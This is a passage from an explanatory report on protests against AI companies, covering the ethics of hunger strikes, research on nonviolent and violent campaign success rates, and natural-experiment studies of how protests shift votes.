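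A hunger strike can therefore be both sincere and coercive, and the coercion is much easier to defend when the target ought to grant the demand anyway. A man who refuses to eat until his former wife comes back to him threatens nobody else, yet he wrongs her by using her conscience to get something she doesn't owe him. A prisoner who refuses to eat until the guards let his family visit also puts pressure on other people's consciences, but he is asking for something he should have had already.

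Callender's demand for a warning does fairly well on this test. Anthropic has told investors that advanced AI could pose existential risks, and its customers can reasonably ask to be told the same, even if the company would choose a calmer heading. The demand for 80% of its money does badly because whether Anthropic should stop its work is what is in dispute. If the company settled such disputes by giving in to fasts, its decisions would depend on who was willing to suffer most.

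Callender's health limits also make the strike less coercive but weaker, because Anthropic can expect it to end before he dies. Strikers who want to apply as much pressure as possible have to seem ready to die, and they are most likely to convince others of this if it is true.

### The striker's life and the duties of friends

Adults may take serious risks with their own lives, as mountaineers do for reasons far less important than the survival of humanity. The World Medical Association applies this principle to hunger strikes in its Declaration of Malta, which it adopted in 1991 and has revised since. Under the declaration, doctors should respect a mentally competent person's informed refusal of food, even when they can foresee the harm, and should never force-feed that person. But they must first make sure the refusal is voluntary. They should talk to the striker in private, because friends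 and family, as well as the authorities, may be pressuring the striker to continue.

Doctors have much less guidance for hunger strikes in the street. *Ethical challenges in health care during collective hunger strikes* (Haselwarter, Kuehlmeyer and Wild, 2024) points out that existing guidelines and research concentrate on strikes in detention. Prisons have a duty to provide medical care, but a person striking on a sidewalk may have only friends to look after them, most of whom support the cause.

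A hunger strike can also harm people other than the striker. Reichstadter has two children, who would have suffered much of the harm if he had died. The belief that drives the AI strikes can also make a striker's death seem like a small loss. If everyone will die within three years, a fatal fast takes away three years of life at most. A 22-year-old who reasons this way and is wrong about AI could lose half a century or more, so anyone considering a fast should plan for the possibility that the forecast is wrong.

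There is also no safe number of days. Callender said he could go without food for 40 days or more, but Trazzi fainted after about a week. The fasting body usually begins to break down at around 40 days, according to The Nation's 2013 article *Starving for Justice*.

Fellow activists have no right to forcibly stop a competent adult from fasting, but they don't have to applaud the choice. They can say frankly that the demand has little chance of being met and that the movement would rather have the striker alive and well next year. They should also be careful about what they reward, because a sign that counts the days can encourage strikers to try to beat a record and make stopping feel like failure. Trazzi stopped when the doctors told him to and assured supporters that the movement would continue, which deserves at least as much praise as endurance.

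Reporters from The SF Standard watched Reichstadter coach Sheremet on nutrition over a video call, and Sheremet told him to "keep it up". Both men meant well, but two people on the same strike are badly placed to tell each other to stop. Someone outside the strike, preferably a doctor, should see the striker alone and agree with him in advance on when the fast must end. Callender was sensible to set health limits, but hunger can impair judgement, so he shouldn't be the only person who applies them. Shwaikh and Gould advise prisoners to discuss beforehand whether a strike is needed and whether it could work in their circumstances. That discussion matters even more for people who are free to protest in other ways.

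A person in despair shouldn't be on hunger strike, and friends who notice the despair should help them get professional care, though this can be hard. Sam Kirchner, who helped start Stop AI and disappeared in November 2025, was not on hunger strike, but friends had seen him become consumed by the fear that AI would harm his sister. Wynd Kaufmyn told Morgan that Kirchner had seemed really depressed, and that she had wanted to help but found him very guarded. Afterwards, members of Extinction Rebellion began mentoring Stop AI in what they call "regenerative culture", which tries to build mutual care into a group. An adviser to Stop AI also urged activists to stop saying that AI may kill everyone by 2027. Activists who believe this can't reasonably be expected to hide it, but they can be honest about how uncertain the date is, especially with frightened young recruits.

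### What past hunger strikes won

*Starving for change* (Scanlan, Cooper Stoll and Lumm, 2008) studied hunger strikes from 1906 to 2004 reported in the New York Times, The Economist and Keesing's, a digest of world news. It found that the strikes were typically small, brief and "relatively successful" against the state, and that they appeal to powerless people with few other political opportunities. Scanlan told The Nation that the target typically makes concessions once someone may die.

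Newspaper data probably overstate how often hunger strikes succeed, because newspapers are more likely to report a strike that wins something. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 strikes succeed, and that newspapers report half of the successes but only one in twenty of the failures. A researcher would then find 50 successes and 45 failures, and conclude that more than half of hunger strikes work, when the true figure is 10%.

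*Characteristics of Inmates Who Initiate Hunger Strikes* (Reeves, Tamburello and colleagues, 2017) used medical records to identify 292 hunger strikes in one American state's prisons over almost eleven years. Of these, 71% lasted three days or fewer, and The Economist would report few strikes that short.

The thesis *Achieving justice by starvation* also uses strikes reported in the media, and sorts them by whether they ended in concession, surrender, death or force. Coalition governments were more willing to make concessions, and strikers had slightly better chances in non-democracies. States learned from earlier strikes how to avoid deaths. None of these findings applies easily to a company, which has no coalition partners and no power to force-feed strikers.

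Individual cases give a better idea of what helps, though these five are examples and can't supply a success rate.

| Strike | Did the target hold the striker? | Demand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khader Adnan, 2015 | Yes, without charge or trial | His own release | Israel released him |
| California prisoners, 2013 | Yes | An end to long solitary confinement | Two legislators promised a hearing |
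| Stanford University students | No | A living wage for more contracted workers | The university agreed on the ninth day |
| Guido Reichstadter, 2025 | No | An end to Anthropic's AI development, and a meeting | No response |
| Elliot Callender, 2026 | No | Any one of eight conditions | Still fasting on the tenth day |

Custody helps hunger strikers because a government that imprisons people becomes responsible for keeping them alive, and it can often grant their demand with a signature. Beautiful Trouble describes the authorities' choice as between "letting you die, and letting you go", which makes sense only if they are holding the striker. Callender can go home and eat whenever he likes, so Anthropic's managers can tell themselves that the outcome is up to him.

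Public sympathy helps too. Hundreds of Palestinians put pressure on the Israeli negotiators by camping outside Adnan's hospital. About 30,000 prisoners joined the California strike at the start, but The Nation observed that they lacked a political movement that could frighten the government. Even strong support doesn't make the tactic safe. Adnan died in an Israeli prison in 2023, after 87 days of another hunger strike. The public is worried about AI, but so far only a few people have gathered around the AI hunger strikers.

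The Stanford case is the most encouraging for them, since the students were free to leave. But a university has a responsibility for its students that Anthropic doesn't have for Callender. The demand was also small. Inside Higher Ed's *A Hunger Strike Epidemic?* reports that Stanford already had a living-wage policy, and that the strikers got it extended to contracted employees who worked less than 30 hours a week.

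### Why a warning is easier to win than a halt

A target has little reason to give in unless refusing would hurt it more than agreeing. Anthropic might lose some goodwill from bad press about one hunger striker, but it would lose its whole business if AI development ended. The harm from adding a warning label would fall between the two. Anthropic could add one without waiting for its rivals or a treaty, anyone could check that it had done so, and the company could remove it later. Callender's plan to go on to OpenAI might also help, because a warning would put Anthropic at less of a disadvantage if its competitor had to carry one too.

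Still, making a small demand isn't enough. Reichstadter asked for a meeting that would have taken perhaps an hour of Amodei's time, and 30 days without food didn't secure it. Trazzi's demand, which also failed, would have bound DeepMind only if every rival also stopped. Both companies could refuse with little consequence, and each may have feared that answering one striker would attract others. Anthropic has the same reason for caution now. If it added the warning, another striker could arrive the next morning and demand the 80%.

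Even if Callender won the warning, Anthropic could continue its research as before. Telling millions of users about the risk might be worth some days of hunger, but not anyone's life.

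## Success rates of nonviolent and violent campaigns

Protesters who expect a catastrophe within a few years have little time to learn by trial and error which tactics work, so many look to history. Members of Stop AI have often cited the research of the American political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan. *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008) found that 53% of major nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 succeeded, compared with 26% of violent ones. They expanded the article into a book with the same title in 2011, and activists now routinely cite the finding as a reason to keep a movement nonviolent.

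Nearly all of these campaigns had maximalist goals that no AI protest group shares, namely overthrowing a government, expelling an occupier or seceding.

### What Stephan and Chenoweth counted

The dataset covers 323 campaigns. Stephan and Chenoweth define a campaign as a series of observable, continuous tactics in pursuit of a political objective. Campaigns usually have recognisable leaders and often a name, which separates them from spontaneous riots, and they can last for days or for years. The authors left out movements for social and economic change, including the American civil rights movement, which supplies most of the classic examples of civil disobedience. (About ten campaigns that fit none of the three maximalist aims got in anyway.)

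Stephan and Chenoweth compiled the nonviolent cases from histories of nonviolent movements, then asked experts what was missing. For the violent cases, they relied mainly on a database of civil wars limited to conflicts with at least 1,000 battle deaths. Both lists therefore favour campaigns that grew large. A protest movement that police broke up in its first month is unlikely to appear, as is an armed group whose members were imprisoned before they fought anyone. Stephan and Chenoweth acknowledge that missing nonviolent failures are the study's major limitation.

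A campaign counted as violent if it used a significant amount of violence, and as nonviolent if it relied mainly or entirely on methods such as strikes, boycotts and demonstrations. Many movements don't fit either label well. The African National Congress, for example, used both violent and nonviolent methods against apartheid.

A campaign counted as a success if it achieved its stated goal within two years of ending and had a discernible effect on the outcome. The book uses a stricter limit of one year from the campaign's peak. Campaigns that won significant concessions, such as limited autonomy for a region that wanted independence, counted as limited successes. All others counted as failures, including those still under way in 2006.

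In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, Chenoweth (2020) extended the count to 628 campaigns, 565 of which had ended by 2019. The overall success rates hardly changed, but the rates for the most recent decade were much lower.

| Period | Nonviolent campaigns that succeeded | Violent campaigns that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 1900–2006 | 53% | 26% |
| 1900–2019 | 51% | 26% |
| 2010–2019 | Under 34% | 8% |

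Over the full period to 2019, 33% of nonviolent campaigns and 61% of violent ones failed. Those that neither failed nor won outright had limited success. Even before the recent fall in success rates, a nonviolent campaign large enough for historians to notice had only about an even chance of winning outright.

### Participation and defections

Chenoweth and Stephan attribute the gap mainly to the number of people who take part. Someone who joins an armed group usually has to leave home, learn to fight and be willing to kill. Staying away from work during a general strike requires much less, so parents, pensioners and people with moral objections to killing can join in. Nonviolent campaigns in the dataset were on average about four times as large as violent ones.

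A large and varied movement can win over people the government depends on. Soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd that could include their relatives, and business owners may decide that the ruler is bad for trade. Armed rebels find it harder to win these people over because they threaten them. Repressing unarmed protesters can also backfire by bringing more people into the streets and leading foreign allies to withdraw their support.

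Nonviolent protest helped East Timor win independence from Indonesia, which invaded in 1975 and had largely destroyed the armed resistance by 1980. From 1988, young activists organised nonviolent protests, often when foreign dignitaries were visiting. In November 1991, Indonesian troops killed more than 200 people in a peaceful funeral procession, and a British filmmaker's footage of the massacre caused outrage abroad. The Timorese also began to seek allies among Indonesians who opposed President Suharto. Suharto fell in 1998, and almost 80% of Timorese voters chose independence the following year. Foreign pressure and the crisis in Indonesia also contributed a great deal to this outcome.

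The statistics support parts of this explanation better than others. Among campaigns that faced a violent crackdown, Stephan and Chenoweth found that the odds of full success rather than failure were about six times as high for nonviolent campaigns. Security forces defected in 52% of successful nonviolent campaigns and 32% of successful violent ones. But across all campaigns, nonviolent methods had no statistically significant effect on the likelihood of security force defections. Stephan and Chenoweth suggest that defections by civilian officials, which they didn't measure, may have mattered more in cases such as Eastern Europe in 1989.

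Among nonviolent campaigns, the odds of success were about 46 times higher when security forces defected. That figure is hard to interpret because soldiers also desert governments that already seem likely to fall. The dataset describes each campaign in its peak year and doesn't record the order of events, so the researchers say they can't establish causes.

### The 3.5% rule

Chenoweth later used the same dataset to ask how many participants a campaign needs. *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule* (Chenoweth, 2024) describes the 3.5% rule as the claim that no government has withstood a challenge by 3.5% of its population during a peak event. The count covers only people visible at that event, such as a mass demonstration, and leaves out those who helped at other times.

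The United States has about 340 million people, so the 3.5% threshold is about 12 million. The San Francisco march of July 2026 drew hundreds, and PauseAI's largest rally drew about 1,000. Even the "No Kings" protests against President Trump in October 2025 drew only about 2% of the population, or nearly 7 million people.

These numbers are less discouraging because 3.5% is not a requirement. Chenoweth points out that most successful nonviolent movements never reached it. Reaching it doesn't guarantee success either. More than 6% of Bahrain's population took part in the uprising that began there in 2011, and it failed. A 1962 revolt in Brunei also passed 3.5% and failed. Both countries were small monarchies with powerful foreign protectors, Saudi Arabia for Bahrain and Britain for Brunei.

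Chenoweth also warns that the figure describes a sample of past movements and isn't a prescription for future ones. Momentum, organisation and leadership probably matter about as much as numbers, and movements often need them before they can attract so many people. Large crowds can also be partly a result of success, since joining a protest is safer and more appealing when the government seems about to fall.

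Activists who set out to reach 3.5% may therefore get there without the strength that earlier movements of that size had. Politics Outdoors' *The 3.5% fallacy* (2025) attributes some of the rule's popularity to the clear target it offers. Earlier movements had no such target, and most had to organise without the internet. Chenoweth says that "no one knows whether the rule will hold" once people deliberately try to reach the threshold, according to the Commons Library, an online collection of resources for activists. Twelve million people who joined a march through an online link would be a weaker force than 12 million whom unions, churches and neighbours had spent years bringing together.

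### The fall in success since 2010

Nonviolent campaigns succeeded most often in the 1990s, when about 65% achieved their aims. Since 2010, fewer than 34% have done so, according to Chenoweth. Violent campaigns have done even worse, at 8%, so the advantage of nonviolence has grown from about two to one to about four to one, even though most nonviolent campaigns now fail.

Chenoweth's research group at Harvard, the Ash Center's Nonviolent Action Lab, reports an even higher failure rate, with about 90% of mass movements demanding democracy since 2010 ending in defeat. These movements are a narrower category than all maximalist campaigns, so the two figures don't necessarily conflict.

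One explanation is that governments have learned to counter nonviolent campaigns. Waging Nonviolence (2017) reported Chenoweth's view that rulers had become better at keeping elites loyal, infiltrating and dividing opposition movements, and defending their legitimacy in public. Nonviolent campaigns had also become slightly more likely to face lethal violence, with 92% facing it after 2007, compared with 80% before.

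By 2020, Chenoweth thought changes in the movements themselves explained more of the decline. Average peak participation had fallen from 2.7% of the population in the 1990s to 1.3% since 2010. Movements relied too much on demonstrations and too little on strikes and other forms of noncooperation, which can disrupt an economy more. Social media helped them gather crowds quickly, but many lacked an organisation that could negotiate or plan the next step. More than half had a violent fringe, up from about a third in earlier decades.

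Dahl, Gleditsch and colleagues (2026), in *Only a Moment in Time?*, cast doubt on much of this. They used a different dataset, which covers campaigns with at least 1,000 participants, and asked whether mass mobilisation for democracy made dictatorships more likely to become democracies. They let the estimated effect vary from year to year between 1900 and 2019, and found that it was positive and statistically significant only from the early 1980s until about 2014.

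Dahl and colleagues then checked whether the usual explanations fit this pattern, and most didn't. Campaigns shrank during the years when they were most effective and grew again after 2010. Coordinated leadership also became less common in those years and more common afterwards. Physical repression was lower in the 2000s and 2010s than in the 1980s. They find it more plausible that international conditions changed what elites stood to gain from reform, but they say this suggestion needs testing. For instance, as the Cold War ended, the United States became less inclined to protect friendly dictators from elections.

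Dahl and colleagues measure transitions to democracy, whereas Chenoweth counts whether campaigns achieved their own goals, so both accounts could be partly right. If Chenoweth is right, the AI protest movement has a problem, since most of its growth in 2026 came from marches and online sign-ups. If Dahl and colleagues are right, organisers have less control over whether a campaign succeeds than activist manuals suggest, and success depends heavily on whether powerful people already have reasons to give way.

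### Missing failures

Critics have focused on campaigns the dataset leaves out. The political scientist Fabrice Lehoucq argued in 2015 that it had missed 13 campaigns in South America, 11 of them nonviolent. Only three of those 11 succeeded, a rate of 27%, which is about the same as for violent campaigns worldwide, though 11 cases from one region are too few to establish much. Chenoweth replied in 2016 that the first version of the data did omit some cases, but that Lehoucq may have used different inclusion criteria.

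Alexei Anisin added in 2020 that the data left out many successful violent revolutions, which would make violence look less effective than it was. Politics Outdoors raises the more general difficulty that the comparison depends on trusting accounts of very different movements, written at different times and in different languages.

Only a very large number of missing failures could, on their own, erase the gap in the raw percentages. Suppose the data contain 100 nonviolent campaigns, 53 of them successful, and historians overlooked another 50 that all failed. The success rate would drop to 35%, still above the 26% for violent campaigns. About 104 overlooked failures would be needed to equalize the rates. Chenoweth and Stephan ran a similar test in their book by treating half of the violent campaigns as failed nonviolent ones, and violent campaigns still didn't do better.

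But raw percentages can't show that nonviolence caused the difference. People may choose nonviolent methods where the government is already weak, or take up arms only where everything else has failed. The book therefore uses regression models to estimate the effect of nonviolence while holding constant things such as the country's population and the government's strength, though these results are more fragile than the raw percentages.

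Failed nonviolent movements may leave fewer records than wars, so historians are especially likely to miss them. Dworschak (2023), in *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, reran the book's eight main models and found that the advantage of nonviolence was not statistically significant in three of them, meaning that chance could plausibly have produced it.

Dworschak then tested how easily missing failures could change the most detailed model that still showed an advantage for nonviolence. The model used only 134 of the 323 campaigns because data on the others were incomplete, and the omitted campaigns included 28 nonviolent failures. Dworschak filled in the missing data for these 28 with statistical estimates, then reran the model 10,000 times, each time adding one of them at random. In most runs, adding one failure made the result statistically insignificant, even by a fairly lenient standard.

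This doesn't rule out an advantage for nonviolence. In that model, nonviolent campaigns were originally estimated to have about 2.6 times the odds of success of violent ones, with a 95% confidence interval from just under 1 (where 1 means no advantage) to about 7. An estimate that uncertain is easily overturned. The three models that covered all 323 campaigns showed a clear advantage for nonviolence.

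The fragile models also control for the number of participants. If nonviolence works mainly by attracting more people, this control removes much of the effect that researchers are looking for, a problem Dworschak acknowledges. Without that control, the advantage of nonviolence was larger and less sensitive to failed campaigns missing from the data, but some other unmeasured difference between the campaigns could still explain it.

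A more recent replication, *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?* (Crabtree and Holbein, 2026), similarly concludes that international data provide no clear basis for saying that nonviolent campaigns are substantially more effective. It also found no evidence that nonviolence backfires. Large nonviolent campaigns have succeeded about twice as often as armed ones, but research has not proved that choosing nonviolence doubles a movement's chances.

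### Riots and armed wings

Another criticism concerns what "nonviolent" means. Dahl and colleagues point out that the dataset identifies violence largely by organised armed conflict, so a campaign could count as nonviolent even if its supporters fought the police or burned cars. By Chenoweth's count, about 40% of nonviolent campaigns had a violent flank. The 51% success rate therefore covers mass movements that weren't armed insurgencies, including many that were far from peaceful throughout.

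In *Sticks, Stones, and Molotov Cocktails* (2018), the sociologists Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley studied unarmed violence in 103 countries that were not democracies between 1990 and 2004. They found that riots were associated with later political liberalisation. One of their examples is the Egyptian revolution of 2011, when crowds attacked police stations and overwhelmed the security forces. Their finding counts against the claim that any violence by protesters makes a movement fail. But riots are also more likely when a government is already in trouble, and the rioters in Egypt were part of an enormous uprising, whereas a few people breaking windows at an AI company would not have that support.

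Chenoweth and Kurt Schock (2015) studied 106 nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006 and found no direct benefit from having an organised armed group fighting alongside them for the same cause. They did find signs of indirect harm, since campaigns with an armed counterpart tended to attract fewer participants, and smaller campaigns succeeded less often. Their case studies were more mixed. In the Philippines, for example, armed groups both helped and hurt the campaign against Ferdinand Marcos.

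Chenoweth's later summary, which the Commons Library quotes, is that organised armed violence appears to reduce a nonviolent movement's chances while unarmed violence "has more ambiguous effects". This counts against Andreas Malm's suggestion that militant wings helped past movements, at least where the militants had guns. It says little about sabotage that harms nobody, which none of these studies isolates. (How radical groups affect public support for moderate ones is a separate matter, which researchers have studied with surveys and experiments.)

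### Terrorist groups

The 26% success rate for violent campaigns comes mostly from rebel armies, some of which held territory or had a foreign government's backing. That rate does not apply to a small group that attacks people to change a policy. Terrorist groups are a closer comparison, and research on terrorism finds that they succeeded less often.

In *Why Terrorism Does Not Work* (2006), the political scientist Max Abrahms examined 28 groups that the US State Department had designated as foreign terrorist organisations. He found that they had achieved three of the 42 policy objectives he identified, or 7%. Groups that mostly attacked military targets, which Abrahms classed as guerrilla groups, achieved all three, while groups that mostly attacked civilians achieved none.

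Abrahms's explanation is that people infer a group's motives from its actions. When a group kills civilians, the public concludes that it wants to destroy their society, whatever its stated demands, and sees no point in making concessions. The same could happen to a group that attacked people over AI, even if it demanded only a modest safety law, because the public would mostly remember the victims.

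Critics dispute the 7% figure. Robert Pape concluded that about half of the suicide attack campaigns he studied were followed by concessions, typically over territory, though his sample was small. William Rose and Rysia Murphy cited the 2004 Madrid train bombings, which killed 191 people three days before an election. Voters removed the government that had sent troops to Iraq, and the new government withdrew them. But the winning party had promised to withdraw the troops before the bombings, so the attackers at most helped elect a party that already agreed with that demand.

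Abrahms's sample probably makes terrorism look less effective than it has been, though nobody knows by how much. A group that wins often disbands or enters government, so it is less likely to be on a list of active terrorist organisations drawn up decades later. The Irgun, which bombed British targets in Palestine before Israel's independence, could not have appeared on it. Peter Krause (2013) also argued that violence can help a group gain recruits and outdo its rivals even when it doesn't advance the cause. That may explain why some groups persist with violence, but it is a poor reason for anyone who cares mainly about preventing extinction to use it.

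### From overthrowing governments to restraining AI companies

Applying this research to AI protest means accepting three comparisons, and each one weakens the evidence.

According to Chenoweth, the statistics don't cover the thousands of campaigns since 1900 that pursued goals other than overthrowing a government, including policy changes and corporate accountability. The Commons Library reports that Chenoweth also warns that the 3.5% rule may not apply to reform movements. *Social movements and the (mis)use of research* (Matthews, 2020) criticises Extinction Rebellion for applying the rule to climate policy in liberal democracies, when the underlying cases mostly involved the overthrow of autocrats. Extinction Rebellion has since joined the protests against AI, and organisers who borrow its methods should avoid applying the rule to AI policy in the same way.

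A policy change could be easier to win than the removal of a dictator, because a president who signs an AI law stays in office, whereas a dictator who gives in may end up in exile or prison. But people who agree on nothing else can unite to remove a hated ruler, while a campaign to ban superintelligence needs them to agree on a particular remedy. Protesters who topple a dictator can also stop protesting, at least for a while. Campaigners would have to keep defending a ban after it passed, because a later government could repeal it as soon as public attention moved on.

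Stephan and Chenoweth found that nonviolent campaigns were more successful against more democratic governments, but this effect largely disappears in the most detailed models in their book. Repression is much less likely to backfire when it consists of a ticket and a court date, as it did for the four people arrested at Anthropic's doors.

The second comparison is between governments and companies. A government needs millions of people to pay taxes, obey officials and go to work, so a general strike can paralyse it. An AI company depends on a few thousand employees, along with investors, customers and suppliers of chips and electricity. Most people who march against it can withhold only a subscription. Twelve million Americans in the streets would frighten Congress, but they might not stop any training runs unless Congress acted.

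The nearest equivalent to a soldier who refuses to shoot is an engineer who refuses to work. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic was such a defection, and the letter signed by more than 1,100 AI company employees suggests that others might follow. If the theory applies to AI companies, protesters should avoid frightening or humiliating staff, because people seldom change sides to join a movement that threatens them. This lesson is reasonable, but none of these studies tested it on companies, and an engineer who resigns is easier to replace than an army that has changed sides.

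Each campaign in the dataset targeted one government and succeeded if that government fell or withdrew. A moratorium on frontier AI would need several governments to agree, including some that don't permit mass protest. Nonviolent campaigns have succeeded 51% of the time since 1900. If a moratorium required separate victories in three countries, and the outcomes were independent, the chance of winning all three at that rate would be about 13%. At the 34% rate of the 2010s, it would be about 4%.

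The outcomes probably wouldn't be independent, because a law in the United States might make a treaty with China easier to negotiate, or it might encourage Chinese companies to catch up. East Timor shows that protesters can sometimes use foreign pressure to influence a government they couldn't defeat alone, but the Timorese only wanted the Indonesian army to leave their territory, and everyone could see when it had left.

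## Effects of protest on public opinion and votes

Most AI protesters want the public to worry about AI and politicians to act on that worry. In the best studies of how other movements' protests changed opinions and votes, large lawful protests helped their cause. Disruptive protests have a more mixed record.

### Using rain to study protest

It is hard to tell whether a protest changed people's minds or happened because their minds were already changing. In the American Economic Association's *Research Highlights Podcast*, the economist Daniel Hungerman illustrates the problem with the first Earth Day, in 1970. One would expect a bigger celebration in Boulder, Colorado, than in Gary, Indiana. But the two cities differ in many other ways, so it would be a mistake to credit Earth Day with every later difference between them.

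Nobody can assign protests to towns at random, but rain does something similar. Fewer people attend a protest in bad weather, and whether it rains in a town on one particular day has nothing to do with the town's politics. Rain therefore makes a natural experiment possible, meaning a study in which a chance event takes the place of random assignment. Researchers proceed roughly as follows:

1. They compare places where it rained on the day of a protest with places where rain was equally likely but didn't fall.
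2. They check that the rain reduced attendance.
3. They compare later votes or opinions in the two sets of places.
4. They divide the difference in votes by the difference in attendance, which gives the number of votes gained per additional protester.

The last step assumes that rain affects votes only by changing how many people attend. If rain also cuts the speeches short or keeps reporters away, the calculation overstates the effect of each additional protester. The comparison in step 3 doesn't need this assumption, because it measures how much good weather on the day helped the movement overall.

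Another difficulty is that one storm can soak fifty neighbouring counties, which provide much less information than fifty independent cases would. Researchers who ignore this will be too confident in their results. They can check for the mistake with a placebo test, which repeats the analysis using rain on days when nobody protested. If rain on those days often predicts votes, something is wrong with the method.

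### Rallies and marches

The best-known study of this kind covers the Tea Party, a conservative American movement that opposed higher taxes and government spending. On 15 April 2009, the deadline for tax returns, between 440,000 and 810,000 people attended more than 500 rallies. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) looked at 2,758 counties and compared those that had at least a tenth of an inch of rain that day with those that had less.

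In the 2010 elections to the House of Representatives, the share of the population that voted Republican was 1.04 percentage points higher in counties where the day of the rallies was dry than in counties where it rained. The Democratic vote hardly differed, which suggests that the rallies brought out additional Republicans more than they converted Democrats. For a county of 100,000 people, the estimates imply that dry weather led to about 83 more protesters and 1,040 more Republican votes, or 12 to 13 votes per additional protester.

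One protester could hardly persuade a dozen voters in an afternoon, and Madestam and colleagues think the rallies mattered largely because people met there and went on organising. By 2010, dry counties had about 13% more local Tea Party organisers than rainy ones, and roughly twice as many people turned out for that year's rallies. In a survey shortly before the election, 12% of people on average strongly supported the movement, and those in dry districts were about six percentage points more likely to do so. Members of Congress also voted more conservatively after large protests in their districts.

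Two checks support these results. Rain on the day of the rallies didn't predict how counties had voted in 2008, before the movement existed. None of the placebo tests, which used rain on earlier dates from 1980 to 2008, produced as large an overall effect.

Some effects of mass participation may last for decades. Between 20 and 25 million people, about one American in ten, took part in the first Earth Day. In *Every Day Is Earth Day*, Hungerman and Moorthy (2023) found that people in places with bad weather that day were less supportive of environmental spending 10 to 20 years later, especially if they had been under 20 at the time. The effect was small. In that younger group, one standard deviation more rain was associated with 0.08 standard deviations more opposition.

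Places with more rain on Earth Day also had a higher proportion of babies with congenital abnormalities in the following decades, as one would expect if Earth Day led to cleaner surroundings. Rain on other days that April generally did not predict these outcomes. The air pollution results are less convincing because only carbon monoxide, of the five pollutants examined, showed a clear effect.

Albion, Michigan, shows how a single day might have lasting effects. Volunteers cleaned up a stretch of river that became a park, the city set up a recycling centre, and the student who led the clean-up went on to a career in environmental work. But many Earth Day events were lessons, litter-picking and tree-planting, so the study is better evidence for the effects of involving millions of people than for the effects of protest in particular.

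The two other natural experiments on peaceful protest are weaker. Larreboure and González (2021) studied whether the Women's March of January 2017 helped women who ran for office the next year. Rain didn't predict how many people marched, so they used an algorithm to pick a combination of weather measurements that did. They estimated that when another 1% of a county's population marched, the vote share of women and other under-represented candidates rose by about 13 percentage points. Their approach is legitimate, but searching through many weather measurements makes it easier to find a pattern by chance.

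Klein Teeselink and Melios, in *Weather to Protest*, used rain to estimate how the Black Lives Matter protests of 2020 affected that year's presidential election. They found that another 1% of the population protesting raised the Democratic vote share by an estimated 3.3 percentage points. But their placebo tests failed. Rain in six of the nine fortnights tested predicted the change in votes when it shouldn't have, and the effect was nearly as large for a fortnight in late April and early May, before the protests began. They suggest that places with a rainy April also tend to have a rainy June. That may be right, but until somebody confirms it, the study can't show that the protests changed votes.

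An analysis from April 2025 pooled the natural experiments but left out the Black Lives Matter study for this reason. The author, who disclosed a donation to PauseAI US, estimated that when another 1% of the population protests, the vote share of the side they favour rises by about 12 percentage points, with a standard error of 4. This estimate rests on only two studies, of the Tea Party and the Women's March. Publication bias, the tendency of researchers and journals to publish positive results more often than others, may also have inflated it. When the author added two hypothetical studies that found no effect, the estimate fell to 6.4 points and was no longer statistically significant.

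The author still gave a 90% probability that protests work in some contexts, and largely agreed with an earlier review by Social Change Lab, a group that researches protest movements. The group had medium confidence that protests can shift votes by 2–5%, but low confidence that they can influence policy. A commenter on *Protest movements how effective are they*, which presents the group's findings, objected that it rated evidence by the number of supporting studies. If researchers ran 1,000 studies of something useless, about 50 would find a statistically significant effect by chance, and a reviewer who counted only those would call the evidence strong. The objection is fair, but the Tea Party result doesn't depend on counting studies.

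### Riots

The rain method has also produced evidence that riots can lose a movement votes. *Agenda Seeding* (Wasow, 2020) examined 137 violent protests that followed the assassination of Martin Luther King Jr. on 4 April 1968. In counties that were at least 90% white, nearby riots reduced the Democratic share of that November's presidential vote by an estimated 5.6 to 7.9 percentage points. Rain in the days before the assassination didn't predict votes, and neither did rain later in April, when few people were rioting.

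Simpler comparisons of similar counties, without the rain method, gave a loss of less than two points. Wasow used a figure of about two points to simulate the election 10,000 times without the riots. The Democrat, Hubert Humphrey, beat Richard Nixon in about 75% of the simulations. This assumes that the rest of the campaign would have stayed the same, which is a strong assumption for a year like 1968.

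Wasow also found that the Democratic vote share rose by 1.6 to 2.5% in counties near nonviolent civil rights protests. This part of the study didn't use rainfall to isolate the protests' effect, so activists may have protested where opinion was already moving their way. But the pattern fits Wasow's explanation that peaceful protests, especially when police or vigilantes attacked them, led newspapers and Congress to discuss civil rights, while riots led them to discuss rioting. The proportion of Americans who called civil rights the country's most important problem rose from about 5% in December 1962 to 48% in mid-1963. In August 1967, about 41% named crime and disorder.

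A later riot seems to have had the opposite effect on voters. Enos, Kaufman and Sands (2019) studied the riot that began in Los Angeles in April 1992 after a jury acquitted four police officers filmed beating Rodney King, a Black man. About a month later, Californians voted on funding for public schools and universities, as they had in 1990. The rioters' grievances had much more to do with schools in poor Black neighbourhoods than with universities, so the researchers compared the change in support for school funding with the change in support for university funding.

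In the Los Angeles area, support for school funding rose by 4.9 percentage points relative to support for university funding. The relative increase was 7.3 points among Black voters and 2.8 points among white voters. It was larger near where the riot started and close to zero in San Diego and San Francisco. A survey found no change in Black residents' attitudes to education spending, so Enos and colleagues think the riot mainly led people who already sympathised to register and vote.

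Both findings can be correct. A riot may mobilise people who live nearby and share the rioters' grievance, while frightening other voters. The nearby sympathisers have more influence over one city's school funding than over a presidential election, where the frightened voters matter more. The Stanford Social Innovation Review quotes Enos warning against applying the 1968 result to the present, because racial tension was near its peak in 1968 and the riots were far more destructive than recent ones.

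Neither case gives much reason to think that violence over AI would succeed. The Los Angeles riot drew in thousands of people with a long-standing local grievance, and 54 people died. A few activists who attacked an AI company would have no such constituency to mobilize as voters, and they would need a national law, so their situation would be closer to the one in which riots lost votes.

### Reading about protest in the laboratory

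Unlike studies based on rainfall, experiments can test which tactics people dislike and why, because researchers can give people the same story about a movement and change only what the protesters did. A meta-analysis by Orazani and colleagues (2021) combined 16 studies, nearly all of them experiments of this kind. Reading about nonviolent protest made people more favourable to the cause by a quarter of a standard deviation (*d* = 0.25), so the average reader was more favourable than about 60% of people in the comparison group.

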